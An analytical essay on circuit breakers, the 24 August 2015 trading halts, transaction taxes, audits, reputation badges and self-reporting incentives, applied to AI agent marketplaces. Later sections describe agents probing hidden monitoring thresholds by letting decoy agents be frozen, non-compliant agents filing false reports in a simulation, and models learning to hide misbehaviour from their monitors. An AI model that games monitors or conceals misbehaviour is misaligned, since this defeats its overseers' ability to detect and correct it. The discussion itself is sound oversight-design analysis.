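*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) provides the most direct evidence against a magnet effect. It covers 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues. Trading activity, aggressive orders and volatility all eased as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. The results were the same whether or not the exchange disclosed its thresholds, and at different levels of high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second.

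The Financial Conduct Authority's *Catching a falling knife* examined sharp falls that triggered halts in single shares on the London Stock Exchange, and concluded that the halts broadly succeeded in cooling the market. Volume and volatility rose just before the halts, according to Markets Media's *FCA* (2017), but this would happen in any sudden crash, with or without a magnet effect.

Older research is divided too, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015). The paper reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, and one that found prices reversing instead in American bond futures.

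Much of the disagreement might come from how long the halts last. If a share typically moves by 2% over a trading day of six and a half hours, it typically moves by about 0.2% in five minutes and 0.4% in fifteen (assuming that price risk grows with the square root of time). If the market closes half an hour into the day, the owner is exposed to a typical move of about 1.9% over the remaining six hours. Investors therefore have much more to gain from rushing to trade before an early close than before a five-minute interruption, when they have little to gain. In Chen and colleagues' model, the market closes for the rest of the day, so the model describes China's 7% rule much better than it describes the short interruptions Clapham studied.

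Short halts can also do harm. *Single stock circuit breakers on the London Stock Exchange* studied the auctions that follow a suspension, using differences in their length that were unrelated to the state of the market in July and August 2011. Longer auctions made trading in the suspended share significantly worse afterwards.

Observers disagree even about the American halts of March 2020. The WFE, the exchanges' own industry body, sees them as effective. According to Investment Executive's summary of its study, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed, but spreads between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold and that the market would probably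 have been fine without the halts. Both accounts fit the data, because we can't tell from the calm after a halt what would have happened without one.

Chen recommends thresholds that reflect a market's normal volatility, so a country with more volatile prices should have wider thresholds. Chen would also look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone, because a large fall after terrible news may just mean that the market is working.

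### When safeguards collided on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges added trading halts for individual securities. Each security has a price band that moves with recent trading. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the security pauses trading for at least five minutes, according to a filing published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

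These halts had their worst morning on Monday, 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia. The SEC's staff later published a research note about it, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary. Several safeguards acted almost at once:

- At 9:25, futures on the S&P 500 reached their 5% limit, which paused trading in them until the stock market opened at 9:30.
- The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, and by 9:45 it had opened 86%.
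- During the day, restrictions on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, took effect in more than 2,000 securities.
- Single-security rules produced 1,278 halts. As InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports, 1,058 of these were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three halts each.

Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, for example by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling the shares. That morning many of the shares had no reliable price, so traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth or protect themselves by selling the shares it held. Restrictions on short selling probably made this even harder.

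The halts then slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened at a very low price, the narrow price bands on NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, limited how fast the price could climb back to normal. According to Financial Advisor, the SEC's staff thought these bands may have caused further halts.

The late opening also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from halting trading, which it does when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The official index uses prices from each share's home exchange, and until a share opened on the NYSE, the index still included its closing price from Friday. If 30% of an index's weight is still at Friday's prices and the rest has fallen by 8%, the index shows a fall of only 5.6%. The official index fell by 5.2% that morning, while the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8% and the real-time value of that fund's shares fell by 8%. The lack of a halt may have been lucky,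 since the fund hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

The safeguards seem to have aggravated a shock that began elsewhere. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than the shares it holds, even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. Investors had placed many orders to sell at any price. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces the halts in funds to a spike in trading volume combined with a retreat by the firms that usually stand ready to trade. 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt.

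### Coordinating halts

One weakness was that the exchanges didn't reopen together. If the listing exchange hadn't reopened a security within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it anyway. The ICI, which represents the fund industry, argued that this may have added to the volatility. The ICI has an interest in blaming the exchanges, but the SEC accepted a remedy for the lack of coordination.

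Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), every exchange must wait after a halt until the listing exchange reopens, however long that takes, and nobody may trade without a price band. Because this makes everyone dependent on one exchange, there is an exception for technical failures. If the listing exchange reports that its systems can't reopen the security, the others may resume trading after ten minutes, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds. The new bands are based on the price limit that caused the halt, because it is closer to recent trading than an older price.

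Traders can still have a reason to rush when markets coordinate their halts. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a theoretical model that traders may bring trades forward to beat a halt and so make prices more variable. The paper also considers a main market and a smaller satellite market that halt together. Some traders switch to the satellite, and prices then become steadier on the main market but more variable on the satellite. The main market also loses liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price.

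Traders don't always move to another venue when an exchange halts trading, however. Benjamin Clapham, Peter Gomber and Sven Panz studied halts on the main German exchange in 2017 while rival venues stayed open. Trading on the rivals fell during the halts, and volatility did not spill over to them. Traders seem to have relied on the main exchange's prices to judge what a share was worth, and few wanted to trade without them.

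A halt can even protect securities that keep trading. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, compared London shares that had just been halted with shares whose prices had almost moved enough to trigger a halt. They concluded that halts may play an important part in stopping poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. The funds of August 2015 differed because their value depended directly on the shares that weren't trading. It is therefore worth checking what else depends on the price of something before halting trading in it.

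### What a transaction tax adds to a halt

A transaction tax can also slow a market down. Tomašev and colleagues hope that their micro-tax on agents would also reduce the risk of a flash crash. Whether the tax would help depends on which trades it stops.

The investor choosing between selling now and selling later owes a flat tax either way, so hurrying still makes sense once the chance of a halt passes 10%. The tax does stop trading that people can do without. Some of that is speculation that makes a fall worse, but some comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day for a small margin. A tax of 0.2% puts a firm that earns 0.05% per trade out of business but hardly deters someone who fears losing 2%. If market makers leave, each hurried sale moves the price further and the halt comes sooner, so the tax and the circuit breaker could be counterproductive together.

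Past taxes on share trades give little reason to expect calmer prices. Sweden introduced one in 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. Steven Umlauf found in 1993 that volatility had not fallen, and that about 60% of trading in the most active Swedish shares had moved to London after the increase. France introduced a narrower tax in 2012 that exempts market makers. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found in 2017 that it reduced trading and made shares less liquid, and they found no support for the theory that such a tax improves a market by changing who trades in it. Neither study covered a tax combined with a trading halt, so the effect of adding a tax to a halt is unknown.

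A surcharge that applies only near a threshold affects timing more directly. If selling now costs an extra 0.4%, the cost of hurrying rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the investor waits until the chance of a halt reaches 30%. The surcharge also creates a small magnet effect, because people will want to sell before it starts. But paying 0.2% to avoid a 0.4% charge is worthwhile only if the chance of the surcharge is above 50%, so the rush to beat a surcharge should be weaker than the rush to beat a halt. As long as the first increase is modest, this supports the tiered design of Tomašev and colleagues, which can raise transaction costs before it stops anything.

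### How AI agents change the problem

Regulators have begun to ask how trading halts would work with AI agents. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents which respond alike to the same events could amplify volatility. She said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026). The Bank of England is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding, and to explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

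According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Bank of England described similar tests to Parliament in the spring, in reply to a committee that accused it of waiting to see what happens. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a view that firms might need predefined circuit breakers in certain higher-risk uses of AI. These are plans and questions so far, and none of the three sources gives results on how agents behave near a halt.

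The biggest difference may be that software loses almost nothing by hurrying. A person who rushes makes mistakes and accepts bad prices, which is why the investor in the example waited until the chance of a halt reached 10%. If rushing costs an agent 0.01% and a halt would cost it 2%, the agent should rush once that chance reaches 0.5%. Agents on a platform could therefore show a strong magnet effect even if human traders in the same position would not. A charge on sudden bursts of requests would restore some of the cost of rushing, but a flat fee per request would not.

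Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding details of monitoring from the agents so that they can't game it. Clapham's results suggest that secrecy might make little difference, although they come from a market with no visible magnet effect to reduce. Secrets are also harder to keep from agents, because an owner with hundreds of cheap agents could let a few get frozen to find the threshold, then keep the others just below it.

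A halt helps the people responsible for AI agents more than the agents themselves, which need far less than 15 minutes to reconsider. Even 15 minutes is short for an owner who has to find out what several hundred agents have been doing. A pause also calms a stock market partly because people with different opinions come in to buy. If most agents run on similar models, they may all reach the same conclusion again when the platform reopens, and the pause will only have delayed the rush. Platforms could use the time to bring in human owners or agents that work differently.

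Agents that delegate work could repeat the troubles of August 2015. Suppose a purchasing agent relies on three others for prices, and the platform freezes two of them. The purchasing agent may stop, or it may keep using old prices and make bad deals, which could lead the platform to freeze it too. Frozen agents can also distort the platform's own measurements. If the platform averages a risk score over 1,000 agents and keeps counting 300 frozen ones at their last, harmless values, the average will understate any rise in risk among the other 700, just as Friday's prices kept the reported S&P 500 too high.

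When a platform halts an agent, it also has to stop the tasks the agent has delegated. Tomašev and colleagues want platforms to track delegated work inside the market so that overseers can interrupt all of it, and to have safe procedures for resuming. A platform can't stop work that an agent has sent to another platform unless the two platforms have agreed to halt together. German traders stayed with the main exchange during its halts because they needed its prices, but an agent that buys data or computing power may not need anything from the halted platform and could leave for another.

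## Do audits and guarantees strengthen reputations or replace them?

A circuit breaker stops an agent once its behaviour looks dangerous. A reputation system can steer customers away from that agent earlier, if the agent's record is accurate and customers have a reason to check it. An audit can make the record more accurate, but a guarantee can remove customers' reason to check it by promising to cover their losses.

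Suppose 80 of a platform's 100 sellers are careful and 20 are careless. Based on customer reviews, 90% of the careful sellers and 60% of the careless ones earn a badge, so 12 of the 84 badge holders (14%) are careless. If an audit takes the badge away from half of those 12, the careless share falls to 8%. Customers can rely on the badge more, so they should pay more to buy from sellers who have it, and careless sellers have more reason to improve.

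Suppose a successful order is worth $100 to the customer and a failed one is worth nothing. Careful sellers fail on 2% of orders and careless sellers on 10%. Customers who can tell the sellers apart will pay up to $98 and $90, so being careful earns a seller $8 more per order. If the platform guarantees a $75 refund for every failed order, customers will pay up to $99.50 and $97.50, and the difference shrinks to $2.

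Sellers' incentives also depend on who funds the refunds. If sellers do, a careful seller pays an average of $1.50 per order in refunds and a careless one pays $7.50. That $6 difference makes up for the smaller premium, and it also rewards care when customers can't tell sellers apart and pay them all the same price.

| Refund rule | Gain per order from being careful, if customers can tell | Gain if customers can't tell |
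|---|---|---|
| No refunds | $8 | $0 |
| Platform pays | $2 | $0 |
| Seller pays | $8 | $6 |

### Buyer protection on eBay and Eachnet

eBay has used both a badge for reputable sellers and a buyer protection programme. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that adding buyer protection reduced the price premium that the badge earned. The guarantee partly replaced the badge. But the quality of sellers also rose, more low-quality sellers left, and total welfare increased by an estimated 2.9%.

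We would expect this from the bottom row of the table, since a seller who pays for failures has a reason to avoid them regardless of what customers know. The 2.9% measures what buyer protection added to a market that already had a badge, not how much eBay would lose by dropping the badge.

Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that stronger buyer protection led to less favourable evaluations in the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, some sellers are honest and others cheat when it is profitable. Protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract more dishonest sellers and encourage them to cheat more. Platform-funded refunds could have that effect in the example above, because they raise a careless seller's price by $7.50 and a careful seller's by only $1.50. It is unclear whether the source of the refunds explains the difference between eBay and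 Eachnet.

eBay also changed what its badge measured. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), an interview with researchers who studied the redesign, eBay thought the old badge was unfair. It relied heavily on reviews, which could reflect things outside a seller's control, instead of actions that eBay could verify. The badge was then the only sign of reputation in the search results, so its criteria could affect which sellers got the business.

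Stricter certification criteria can also help newcomers. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) studied a change that made eBay's certification more demanding in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*. More sellers entered the markets where certification had become harder to get, probably because they faced fewer certified rivals. Some established sellers improved their service to stay certified, and overall quality rose slightly.

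### When rules depend on the score

Official use of a score can do more damage than a guarantee, because it gives people a reason to want a high score even if nobody believes the score. Credit ratings are the best-known case. A rating agency tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Regulators also use ratings, for example by letting insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

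*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how this second use affects the agency's incentives. A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose 60 of 100 bonds are sound, and checking each bond costs the agency $1. A top rating that investors trust is worth $5 to the issuer of a sound bond, plus y dollars for the favourable treatment that regulators give to top-rated bonds.

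- If the agency checks every bond and gives only the sound ones a top rating, it can charge 60 issuers 5 + y dollars each. After paying $100 for the checks, it earns 200 + 60y dollars.
- If it gives all 100 bonds a top rating without checking, investors learn nothing from the rating. But each issuer will still pay y for the regulatory treatment, so the agency earns 100y dollars.

The second strategy pays better once y exceeds $5, even if investors know that the ratings are worthless. The agency keeps its customers because the rules still reward a top rating.

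In Opp and colleagues' full model, a modest regulatory advantage for highly rated securities can make ratings more or less informative, but it always increases the volume of those securities. So using a score in rules isn't always harmful. The danger grows as the privileges attached to the score become more valuable relative to the information in it.

Regulators have struggled to undo this dependence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, among other reforms. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the reforms failed because regulators thwarted Congress's intent.

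### Restaurant inspections with a public grade

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it made them display the results. In November 1997, a hidden-camera television report showed dirty kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing an A, B or C card after each inspection for restaurants to put in the window. The inspections continued as before, so the change is a fairly direct test of adding a public reputation to an audit.

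Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined inspection results, hospital records and tax data on restaurants' revenue. Before the hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue on average than they would have with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

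If the last figure is right, inspections and hygiene grades reinforced each other. A grade depends on an inspection, so it could have achieved nothing on its own, and any extra benefit came from combining the two.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall in illness probably had another cause. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state and peaked in 1994. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they captured much of the recovery but not the peak. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak.

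When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other counties in Southern California, they found a similar apparent effect of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. With those counties as the comparison group, the estimated benefit of the cards disappeared.

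In a reply defending their conclusion, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the main source of the outbreak seems to have been one large egg ranch, which later pasteurised its eggs.

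The timing is also a problem for Jin and Leslie's explanation. The apparent effect was already present across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. By their count, about 85% of Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a card in that quarter. It is hard to see how so few cards could have cut illness across the rest of Southern California at once.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue and inspection scores, so the cards seem to have given restaurants a reason to seek better grades. But there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill as a result.

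Higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner either, because public grades can affect how inspectors score. In Los Angeles, an A requires 90 points out of 100, and a suspicious number of restaurants score exactly 90. Some violations cost 2 or 4 points depending on how severe the inspector thinks they are. In 2017 the county added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with only two 4-point violations used to score 92, an A, but under the new rule it would score 89, a B. If the inspector recorded one of them as a 2-point violation, the restaurant would score 94 and keep its A.

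Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, studied a rule meant to make letter grades stricter. Inspectors were 46% more likely to record the smaller deduction when the rule put the grade at stake than in similar inspections where it didn't, so the rule made the underlying audit less accurate. Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, had found the same problem in Las Vegas, where inspectors in some cases left out 31–90% of certain minor violations when these were likely to affect the grade.

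The problem extends beyond those two places. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in the grading, including grade inflation in San Diego.

How a platform presents the results also matters. Dai and Luca, in *Digitizing Disclosure*, worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores online. Posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent alert for the worst ones reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one, which suggests they cleaned up, although more lenient inspections could produce the same pattern.

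### Who pays the auditor?

An audit can improve a reputation only if the auditor reports honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

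For two years, the researchers ran a different system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. But the researchers changed several things together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

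The parts may have depended on each other. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation loses a client worth $1,000, and an honest measurement takes $100 of work. If repeat checks catch 20% of false reports and getting caught costs the auditor $1,500, the expected penalty for a false report is $300.

| System | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant pays, no checks | $1,100 | $0 | No |
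| Plant pays, with checks | $1,100 | $300 | No |
| Central payment, no checks | $100 | $0 | No |
| Central payment, with checks | $100 | $300 | Yes |

Here, central payment and checks achieve nothing unless they are combined. Central payment ends the pressure to please the client, but an auditor can still save effort by inventing a reading. The checks are strong enough to prevent that laziness once the pressure from clients is gone, but too weak to overcome the pressure itself.

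More auditing doesn't always help, though. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, conducted with the state's own inspectors. The experiment doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors could choose, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, and the researchers estimated that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

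Random assignment therefore helped in the audit experiment, where it stopped plants from choosing a friendly auditor, but not in the inspection experiment, where it stopped inspectors from using what they knew about the plants.

A reputation score can supply that kind of knowledge on an agent platform. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are harmful, and half of these are among the 200 agents with the lowest scores. If the platform can run 200 audits, random ones would reach about 20 harmful agents, while auditing the 200 lowest scorers would reach 50. But the platform would then never audit the other 50. Using 150 audits on low scorers and 50 on a random sample of the remaining agents would reach about 41 harmful agents and give the platform some idea of how many harmful agents its scores miss.

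The lesson about payment probably applies to AI agents too. Tomašev and colleagues' design uses licensed private auditors, who would face the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors if owners could choose and pay them. Repeat checks should be cheaper for software, since a second auditor can often rerun a test without visiting anyone. But they will miss errors that both auditors make, and such shared errors are likely if both use similar models.

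### Scores that control an agent's access to work

Several proposals would bar AI agents below a certain reputation score from some kinds of work. This would make the score more like a credit rating, because owners would want a high one even if customers never looked at it. If a high score also exempted an agent from audits or deposits, a scoring service paid by owners would be similarly tempted to sell that exemption.

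The restaurant grades suggest avoiding a single cut-off where possible. If an agent needs 90 points for access to payments, whoever scores it at 89 will face pressure to raise the score to 90. A spending limit that rises gradually with the score would make that extra point matter much less.

*AgentCity* proposes that economic success should never affect an agent's reputation. This seems sensible, because an agent can profit by harming others. People set the parameters for calculating reputations, so the agents have no say in them. But the rule leaves the score dependent on the quality of the evaluations behind it, and if those are poor, the agent's profits can't be used to correct it.

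Gating also works badly if new identities are cheap. Suppose a new agent has to complete 50 small jobs before it can take valuable ones, and earns 5 cents less on each than an established agent would. Starting again under a new name then costs the owner only $2.50. The threat of losing a reputation won't deter an owner who could gain $100 by cheating a customer. Requiring 2,000 jobs would raise the cost to $100 but also keep out many honest newcomers.

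A refundable deposit of $100 could achieve the same with much less delay. The owner funds this guarantee, which compensates the victim and makes it more expensive to discard an identity, so it strengthens reputation rather than replacing it. AgentCity instead ties every agent to a human owner, who bears the sanctions. That works only as long as owners can't easily invent new owners.

### Testing reputation and checks together

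Reputation systems depend on people or agents reporting what they see, and some of those reports will be dishonest. On eBay, some sellers retaliated with bad ratings against buyers who had rated them badly. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback, and the overall quality of the marketplace improved, according to Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan's *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*.

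Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested defences against false reports in three simulated environments, where AI agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. The rules came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. In each run, half the agents were of a type that complied with the rules and half of a type that tended not to. Agents could report each other over 15 rounds, and an agent the platform removed earned nothing more.

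Each environment had four versions of the non-compliant agents, which made 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each enforcement rule separated non-compliant agents from compliant ones. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table gives each rule's average and lowest score across the 12 settings.

| What the platform does with a report | Average | Lowest |
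|---|---|---|
| Removes the reported agent at once | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Has a small language model check the report first | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if the check fails | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| Weighs it by the reporter's reliability before checking | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| Does the same, with a growing penalty for false reports | 2.8 | 1.77 |

Checking reports did better than immediate removal in all 12 settings, though only slightly in one. Removing unsuccessful reporters, a much heavier penalty, gave the best average. It also gave the worst single result, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes too. The last rule in the table ranked first or second in 11 settings, so a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face would have good reason to prefer it.

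The reliability score starts at 2/3 and changes with each checked report. If a reporter has made v valid and f false reports, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

The platform adds up the reliability of everyone who reports an agent and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. A new reporter's reliability is high enough to trigger a check alone. A reporter with three false reports and no valid ones has a reliability of 1/3, so it can't trigger a check unless someone else also reports the agent.

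In the version with growing penalties, the first false report counts as k false reports, the second as 2k and the third as 3k. If k is 3, the same three false reports count as 18, and the reporter's reliability drops to 2/21. Triggering one check would take seven such reporters. A false report never removes the reporter, so an honest agent that makes a mistake loses influence but can keep working.

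This is the closest available test of adding a reputation system to an audit of AI agents. The last rule did better than checking alone in 10 of the 12 settings, and it needed less computing for the checks in eight. In the two settings where it did no better, the non-compliant agents' instructions made them aggressive but didn't mention misusing reports, so there may have been less dishonest reporting for the reliability score to filter out.

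The test can't show whether the reputation system would work without the checks, because the reliability scores are based on the checks' results. The test also measures which agents the platform removes rather than how much harm remains, so a better result needn't mean a proportional fall in harm.

Real platforms would be harder to protect, even though few are likely to have rule-breakers as half their population. Real agents don't divide neatly into two types, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on the model that checks the reports. That model and the agents in the main experiments both came from the Qwen family, so they may share some blind spots. If the checker rejects true reports of one kind of harm, the agents that report it will be treated as less reliable, and the platform will be less likely to check the next report.

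## When do taxes, fines and freezes make reporting less honest?

The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments reported each other, but an externality tax often depends on owners reporting themselves. The tax has to be based on a measure of harm, and the owner tends to have the best data. A platform can work out some charges without asking the owner, such as a fee for adding near-duplicates to the platform's own database. But it can't easily see that an agent leaked a customer's files or sent false information to someone on another platform. The owner's logs may be the only evidence of these harms, and an owner who keeps complete logs gets a higher tax bill.

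### A tax, an audit and a freeze

The following model uses made-up numbers. An agent does some harm, and its owner can declare or conceal it. An owner who declares the harm pays a tax of 10. The platform audits 10% of owners, audits always find concealed harm, and an owner who is caught pays 100 in total. Concealing harm therefore costs 10 on average, the same as declaring it. In this model, owners declare harm when the two cost the same.

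The tax and the audits reinforce each other here. The tax alone gives owners no financial reason to prevent harm, because they declare nothing when concealing harm carries no penalty. Audits alone don't give them a reason either, because owners can declare harm without paying for it. With both, each harmful act costs the owner 10, so an owner who can prevent it for 8 will do so.

Now the platform adds a circuit breaker that freezes an agent whenever its owner declares harm or an auditor finds it. A freeze costs the owner 20 in lost business. Declaring harm now costs 10 + 20 = 30, while concealing it costs an average of 0.1 × (100 + 20) = 12, so owners conceal. To make concealing harm cost as much as declaring it, the platform has to audit 25% of owners, since 0.25 × 120 = 30.

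For a tax t, a fine P and a freeze that costs F, the audit rate that restores honesty is

(t + F) / (P + F).

| Cost of a freeze | Cost of honesty | Cost of concealment at a 10% audit rate | Audit rate that restores honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 10.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 30 | 12 | 25% |
| 100 | 110 | 20 | 55% |

Owners of the busiest agents lose the most from a freeze, so they have the strongest reason to hide harm. If audits detect only half of concealed harm, the required audit rates double. The rate in the last row would then be 110%, so even auditing everyone would not make those owners report honestly.

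A reputation system can have the same effect as a freeze. If known harm also costs the owner 30 in future business through a lower score, an owner who reports harm loses 60 and one who conceals it loses 15, so the platform has to audit 40% of owners to remove the incentive to conceal. Each added layer that penalises declared harm increases the auditing the platform needs.

The freeze slightly improves deterrence, because the cheapest way to get away with harm now costs 12 instead of 10. But it also leads owners to conceal harm, which then does more damage. Suppose there are 100 harmful acts a month, and each does 1 unit of harm if the platform learns of it at once and 4 units if it doesn't. If owners report every act, the total is 100 units. If the freeze prevents ten acts but leads owners to conceal the other 90, and audits find nine of those, the nine do 9 units of harm and the remaining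 81 do 324. The total rises to 333 units, so the freeze is counterproductive.

Raising the fine from 100 to 280 would restore honesty without more audits, if owners could pay it. Another remedy is to freeze agents based on evidence the owner doesn't control, such as complaints from trading partners. If that evidence reveals every case, the freeze costs 20 whether or not the owner declares the harm. Concealment then costs 30 (20 for the freeze and 10 for the expected fine), the same as honesty, so auditing 10% of owners is enough again. Independent evidence also helps when an agent writes its own logs, since a model trained against its own monitor may learn to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it.

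### Gentler treatment for owners who come forward

The platform can also give honest owners a shorter freeze. At a 10% audit rate, concealment costs an owner 12 on average. Reporting honestly costs 10 in tax, so an owner will still come forward if the shorter freeze costs no more than 2. That is a tenth of the cost of the full freeze, which a concealing owner has a one-in-ten chance of facing.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the theory behind this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. People who report themselves pay a penalty that is certain but no higher than the average penalty they could expect if they kept quiet. Causing harm still costs them about as much as before, so they are still deterred. The enforcer saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who report. Those people also avoid a small risk of a large penalty by paying a modest one,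 which could matter a great deal to a small owner who couldn't survive a loss of 120.

Honest owners should still face some penalty, however. If reporting harm cancelled the tax as well as the freeze, owners could cause harm without paying for it. Lenience also can't replace audits. If the platform audited only 5% of owners, concealment would cost 6, and even an owner who faced no freeze would rather hide the harm than pay the tax.

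Under one such programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted their enforcement away from companies that came forward. These companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

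An earlier, 2008 version of Toffel and Short's paper found strong evidence of these effects among facilities with clean records but none among facilities with worse histories. The companies also chose whether to report, and those that already meant to improve may have been more willing to report. The study therefore supports treating a voluntary report as a good sign, especially from an owner with a clean record, but it is much weaker evidence that leniency makes careless owners honest.

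Competition authorities go further and offer full immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The economist Nathan Miller found that cartel discoveries rose after the US Department of Justice made its offer more generous in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This is consistent with the offer first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. A similar offer might work against owners whose agents fix prices together, because each owner would worry that another would confess first. An owner hiding harm done by a single agent would not face this pressure, because there is no accomplice who could confess.

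### Penalties for only one kind of mistake

Auditors and rating agencies report on others, and heavier penalties can make them too pessimistic rather than too quiet. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to punish them. An agency can be sued or punished for giving a good rating to a company that then defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a poor rating for a company that survives.

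*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) covers American corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. After the Act, the odds that a bond had a low ("speculative") rating were 1.19 times as high as before, other things being equal. The odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating for a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

Investors also paid less attention to bad news from the agencies. Before the Act, a downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average and the company's share price by 2.46%. Afterwards, it lowered them by 0.65% and 1.25%. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before. These price reactions are better evidence than the false warnings, because most low-rated bonds don't default in any given year, however good the ratings are.

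Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that credit rating agencies lowered ratings to protect their reputations, and that investors therefore discounted the downgrades. The effects were stronger in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future business to lose because they faced little competition from their smaller rival, Fitch.

Later research disputes the overall result. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, examined 1,180 rating events, some from before the financial crisis. Downgrades after the Act moved the prices of simple companies' bonds by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than downgrades before the crisis did, so the ratings had become more informative. There was no significant change for complex companies, which are harder to assess.

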